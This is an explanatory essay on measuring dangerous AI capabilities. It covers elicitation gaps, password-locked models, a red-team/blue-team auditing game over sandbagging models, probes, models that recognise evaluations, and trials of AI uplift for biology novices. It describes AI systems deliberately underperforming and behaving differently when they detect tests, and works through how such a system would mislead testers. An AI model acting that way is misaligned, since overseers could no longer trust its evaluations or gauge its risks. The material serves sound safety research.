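Developers also use test scores to judge whether an AI system could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They want to know how much harm a person could do with the system's help. Nobody can safely measure that, so testers measure something close to it, such as performance on a hacking exercise or harmless laboratory work. The score understates the danger if testers used a poor prompt or withheld useful tools, or if the system deliberately underperformed. It can also overstate the danger if answering questions about laboratory work is much easier than helping a beginner do it.

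### Strong elicitation on a few tasks

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the abilities a model exhibits from those it possesses. A model possesses an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that does not itself supply the ability. Asking a model to answer as a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not.

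The score with a standard prompt can serve as the proxy index, and the score after serious elicitation on a few random tasks as the direct measurement. The difference between them is the *elicitation gap*. Suppose a system solves 30% of 400 tasks with a standard prompt. Testers then choose 40 of these tasks at random and spend weeks on better prompts, tools and further training. The system solved 12 of the 40 before this work and solves 18 after it, because it now solves eight that it had failed and fails two that it had solved. The gap is 15 percentage points, so the difference estimator gives a corrected score of 45%. With only 40 tasks, the gap has a standard error of 7.5 points and a 95% interval from about 0 to 30.

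Testers can use prompts and tools to show that a system has an ability, but not that it lacks one, because someone else may later find a prompt that works better. They can therefore underestimate the system's abilities without knowing by how much, just as a ground crew counting ducks can miss some.

### Models with a known hidden ability

To measure how much an elicitation method misses, researchers need a model whose true ability they know. They can train a model to hide an ability that they can unlock, much as wildlife biologists test counting methods on a known number of duck decoys.

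Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, further training on a single correct demonstration often recovered most of it. Recovering it on multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. With good demonstrations, the models came close to their password performance on every task except explaining mistakes in code, where a large gap remained. Demonstrations from a weaker model left a gap no matter how many they used.

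When the researchers had no good demonstrations but could recognise good answers, they still recovered most of the hidden ability with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers. This worked as long as the model's early attempts were not too poor. Greenblatt and colleagues conclude that training may be unreliable for abilities beyond those of human experts, because nobody can demonstrate them.

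Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set up a harder test in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. *Sandbagging* is their term for a model concealing its true capabilities. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, split into two teams. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a blue team had to identify the sandbagging models. The red team also gave some models harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives, to provoke false alarms.

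Among the sandbagging models, Cedar imitated a much smaller model on many kinds of task. Oak did so only on hacking exercises, and only when its tools were described in the usual format. The blue team had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them, then another 80 in which it could train them. The table shows the probability the team gave that each model was sandbagging. A judgment counted as correct if the team gave a sandbagging model at least 90% or a benign model at most 50%.

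| Model | Truth | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Before it could train the models, it suspected all three benign ones and recommended deploying only Cedar. It had relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts, but prompts raised the scores of some benign models more than Cedar's. Yew was a copy of the team's small trusted reference model, padded to look larger, and the team suspected it because it did worse than a model of its apparent size should.

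Training worked much better. Training on a single correct demonstration from the task restored both sandbagging models' full ability. The blue team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking exercises, so the result for those exercises comes from an analysis after the game.

Training can also make the gap too large. It raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by 35 points, while supplying the password raised it by only 13. Some of the excess may be luck, because the testers trained each model for many rounds and kept the round with the best score on the evaluation itself. With one attempt at each of the 78 exercises, picking the best of ten equally good rounds could raise the score by as much as about 9 points by chance. The rest of the excess suggests that training did more than undo the concealment. The 13 points are the better estimate of what Oak was hiding, but the 35 points are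 more relevant for a model that criminals could download and train themselves.

Training also improved benign models. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the trusted reference model gained 10 on a set of reasoning tasks. A tester who treats every 10-point gain as evidence of sandbagging would therefore wrongly flag benign models. Removing sandbagging is easier than detecting it, because a developer can train every model and use the higher score without working out why it rose. Taylor and colleagues recommend this in the short term. It will sometimes overstate what a model could do as released, but that is the safer error when the ability is dangerous.

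The demonstration had to come from the right task. Training on other tasks exposed Cedar, which underperformed broadly, but did not work against selective sandbagging like Oak's. Training the models to stop refusing requests recovered no lost performance from either. Greenblatt and colleagues had found, more encouragingly, that training on one kind of problem could unlock a model's abilities on others, even when those were locked behind different passwords. Oak's red team had deliberately tied the underperformance to the format of the tool descriptions, so tasks without tools showed little underperformance for training to correct.

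These recovery rates come from very few models. Both sandbagging models in the final game started from the same base model, and only one blue team took part. Even if that team had classified all five models correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly have been as low as 55%. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms because of its own goals or reasoning. But such a model might write down its plan while reasoning, which Cedar and Oak didn't need to do.

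### Looking for signs of underperformance

Testers would not need to train each model if they could recognise sandbagging from the answers alone. They might be able to do this by adapting *symptom validity tests*, which psychologists use to detect patients who exaggerate memory problems. Someone who knows none of the answers to 100 four-option questions should get about 25 right by guessing, with a standard error of about 4. A score of 10 would show that the person knew many of the answers and avoided them.

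*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this test on small language models instructed to underperform. The models favoured particular answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. If the correct answers are evenly spread, a model that always picks the second option scores about 25%, the same as if it were guessing. The test would also miss a model like Cedar, because imitating a weaker model usually means scoring above chance.

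Another approach uses a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In the auditing game, probes trained to recognise dishonesty gave consistently high readings for Cedar across many tasks, but the blue team did not trust the readings enough to act on them. The probes also responded to harmless double negatives. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reviews later work and reports that probes behave differently from model to model and generalise poorly across types of deception. Analysts therefore need to check a threshold set on one model before using it on another, as with any correction factor applied in a new setting.

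### When a system recognises the test

Animals react to surveyors too, as when ducks leave a pond before the ground crew arrives, but they don't react to the consequences of a high count. An AI system that recognises a test could change how much of its ability the test detects because a high score would have consequences. The gap measured on cooperative systems would then be the wrong correction to apply.

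Suppose cooperative systems solve 45% of a set of tasks with a standard prompt and 60% with the best prompt, a gap of 15 points. Another system has the same ability, but it recognises 80% of the tasks as tests and deliberately fails half of those it could otherwise solve. If better prompts do not stop this, both of its scores fall by 40%, to 27% and 36%. Testers who add the usual 15 points to its standard-prompt score would estimate its ability at 42%, far below the true 60%. Its measured gap is only 9 points, so they would also conclude that it needed less elicitation than the others.

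Researchers have good evidence that AI systems can recognise tests, but less evidence that they act on this. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that leading models can often tell when someone is evaluating them. Their benchmark measures how well a model distinguishes tests from ordinary use and how easy each test is to recognise. The second measure could help testers choose direct measurement tasks that look like real use.

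*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) summarises earlier studies of model behaviour. In one, only five of 25 models had a compliance gap of more than 1%, meaning that their willingness to follow requests depended on whether they seemed to be under observation. Another found that models behave much the same whether or not they mention being in a test. Models also appear to be more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests. This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary benchmarks, but a question about dangerous pathogens may look like both kinds of test. A small compliance gap also does not establish that a model is trying its best on hard tasks, because compliance is different from ability.

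Testers often measure a model's awareness of being tested by counting how often it mentions that it may be in a test. This count is a proxy and can drift. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that the model voiced less awareness than its predecessor, but further analysis suggested that it could often distinguish tests from real use without saying so. A fall in the count may therefore mean that the model recognises fewer tests or that it mentions them less often. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi reports that Anthropic saw more voiced awareness in this later model than in other recent models, while a different measure suggested the opposite.

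A safety margin can cover the usual variation in elicitation gaps. Suppose a developer has measured the gap on ten cooperative systems and found an average of 15 points with a standard deviation of 8. If the next system comes from the same population and the gaps are roughly normal, a one-sided 95% limit for its gap is

$$15 + 1.83 \times 8 \times \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{10}} \approx 30 \text{ points}.$$

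The developer would treat a system that scores 27% as if it might reach 57%. That is still below the 60% in the example, because none of the ten systems hid any ability. A larger sample of cooperative systems would shrink the margin and put the estimate further below 60%. Models trained to hide an ability are the only practical source of data on uncooperative behaviour, but the gap between their test scores and their actual ability depends on how the researchers chose to train them.

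### Biology questions and laboratory work

To check whether a test overstates a dangerous ability, researchers can directly measure whether people achieve more with the system than without it, a gain they call *uplift*. Uplift can be very different for written problems and for laboratory work.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 biology novices difficult questions and computer tasks from eight benchmarks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also did better than experts who had the internet but no AI on three of the four benchmarks with expert results. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models.

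In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested 153 people in a real laboratory. Most were undergraduates, and all had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them internet access and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks without guidance from staff. The core sequence was growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

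| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on biology benchmarks (Zhang and colleagues) | | | 4.16 (2.63–6.87) |
| Completed the core laboratory sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Success on a typical laboratory task, modelled afterwards | | | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |

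The last row comes from a model that Hong and colleagues fitted after seeing that few people had finished. It combines all five tasks and gives an 85.5% probability that AI helped. Participants with AI also got further through the procedures, with higher completion at 21 of 22 steps. The trial therefore does not show that AI made no difference. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, from the group that ran the trial, concludes more cautiously that the result gives some confidence that AI had no large effect.

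Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks overstate how much AI helps novices because experts write the questions. A novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video is better than text at showing how to handle cells. Participants may also have benefited less from the AI because they used it poorly. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. But participants who used the AI more were not significantly more successful at cell culture, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

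### Why the trial does not give a correction factor

The ratio of laboratory uplift to benchmark uplift is too uncertain to predict laboratory uplift precisely for later systems. The ratio is 1.42/4.16, or 0.34, with a 95% interval from about 0.15 to 0.75 if the two estimates are independent. For a later system with a benchmark uplift of 8, the laboratory estimate would be 2.7, with a range from 1.2 to 6.0. This range is too wide to distinguish a slight benefit from a very large one, and it assumes that the ratio has not changed.

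Most of this uncertainty comes from the trial. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead on the core sequence. The planners had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% in the share who finish would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as this trial had.

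A more precise trial would still provide only one point, which cannot determine the shape of the relation. The ratio estimate for the later system is 2.7. Subtracting the observed difference of 2.74 from the benchmark uplift gives 5.3. A power curve, on which a system that adds nothing on the benchmark also adds nothing in the laboratory, gives 1.7. All three rules fit the 2025 results exactly. Those results are also not a proper calibration sample, because the two studies used different people and different tasks.

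The relation between the proxy and direct measurement has probably also changed. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the chat transcripts and notebooks from the DNA assembly task. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials. Only 12 of them completed the task, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had ordered several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used a combination and method that could have worked, so the success rate at the hands-on stage was up to 41%, not 21%.

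Rodriguez and colleagues attribute part of the problem to wrong advice from the AI models, and report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. If all 60 people who ordered materials had chosen correctly and 41% had then succeeded, there would have been 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. But a factor that included the 2025 models' errors would still understate the help from models that no longer make them.

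*BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether AI systems can plan complete DNA assembly projects. GPT-6 Astra, the best system, scored 30.6% overall and passed 27.0% of its attempts at writing full protocols. It rarely failed for lack of basic knowledge, and an experienced molecular biologist would routinely make the checks it missed. Given ten attempts at each of 50 protocols, it wrote at least one correct version for 36 (72%). A beginner who picks a version at random would therefore have a correct plan about 27% of the time, while an expert who can recognise the right one could have it up to 72% of the time. An uplift factor measured on novices would therefore not suit experts.

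Better benchmarks can reduce how much their scores need to be corrected. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks based on raw data from routine experiments. OpenAI argues that benchmarks built from images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. The new tasks are closer to laboratory work, but they do not measure whether a person advised by the system can carry out the experiment.

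### Acting before the evidence is complete

Benchmarks were more useful for safety when AI systems scored below experts on them. A system that cannot answer basic questions about a procedure, even after strong elicitation, is unlikely to guide a novice through it, but a high score does not show that a system could. Leading systems now beat experts on most of these tests, as METR (2026) points out in a post by one of the trial's co-authors, so benchmarks alone can no longer rule out the danger.

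One response is to treat a dangerous ability as present until testers can rule it out. Safeguards take months to build, so a developer that waits for a trial to find large uplift may have none ready. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, because models, tools and users' skills are all improving. The drawback is that safeguards sometimes block legitimate scientific questions, and a developer may have to keep them for years to guard against a danger that does not exist.

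Others would require direct evidence of uplift before imposing such burdens. The trial partly supports them, because specialists and experienced forecasters expected a benefit that did not appear. They had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish the core sequence. But direct evidence takes a long time to gather. Preparing and running this trial took four people more than a year, and AI companies released four new leading models during the eight weeks it ran.

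METR's post proposes a compromise: companies keep using benchmarks for each release, and researchers run a trial about every six months to check what the scores mean. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for one leading biology benchmark and an estimated $0.4 million for another. The proposal works best for models that a company hosts itself, because the company can tighten their safeguards if a later trial shows more uplift than expected. It cannot do this once it has released a model for anyone to download, so there is a much stronger case for caution before the evidence is available.

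Even a precise uplift figure would not translate directly into risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that its forecasters associated a hypothetical trial result, in which AI made novices five times as successful, with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is an expert judgement that no one has calibrated against direct measurement.

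In February 2026, Anthropic included evaluation awareness and the ability to sabotage work among its tests of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, concludes that the model's abilities do not exceed those of the company's most capable model. This comparison needs no correction factor if elicitation errors affect both models equally. But if the newer model recognises more tests and underperforms on them, the comparison understates its abilities.

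In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited help to people who could not otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons, but was less certain how much it might speed up people who already had expertise. Anthropic cautiously treated the stronger Claude Mythos 5 as able to help with known weapons. It judged that the model fell short of the threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced groups.

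Here the safety margin is a verbal judgement rather than points added to a score. The novice trial can do little to check that judgement, because the remaining doubt is about skilled people working on something new. METR's post calls for starting pilot studies with expert teams now. Experts are harder to recruit than novices, and success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure.
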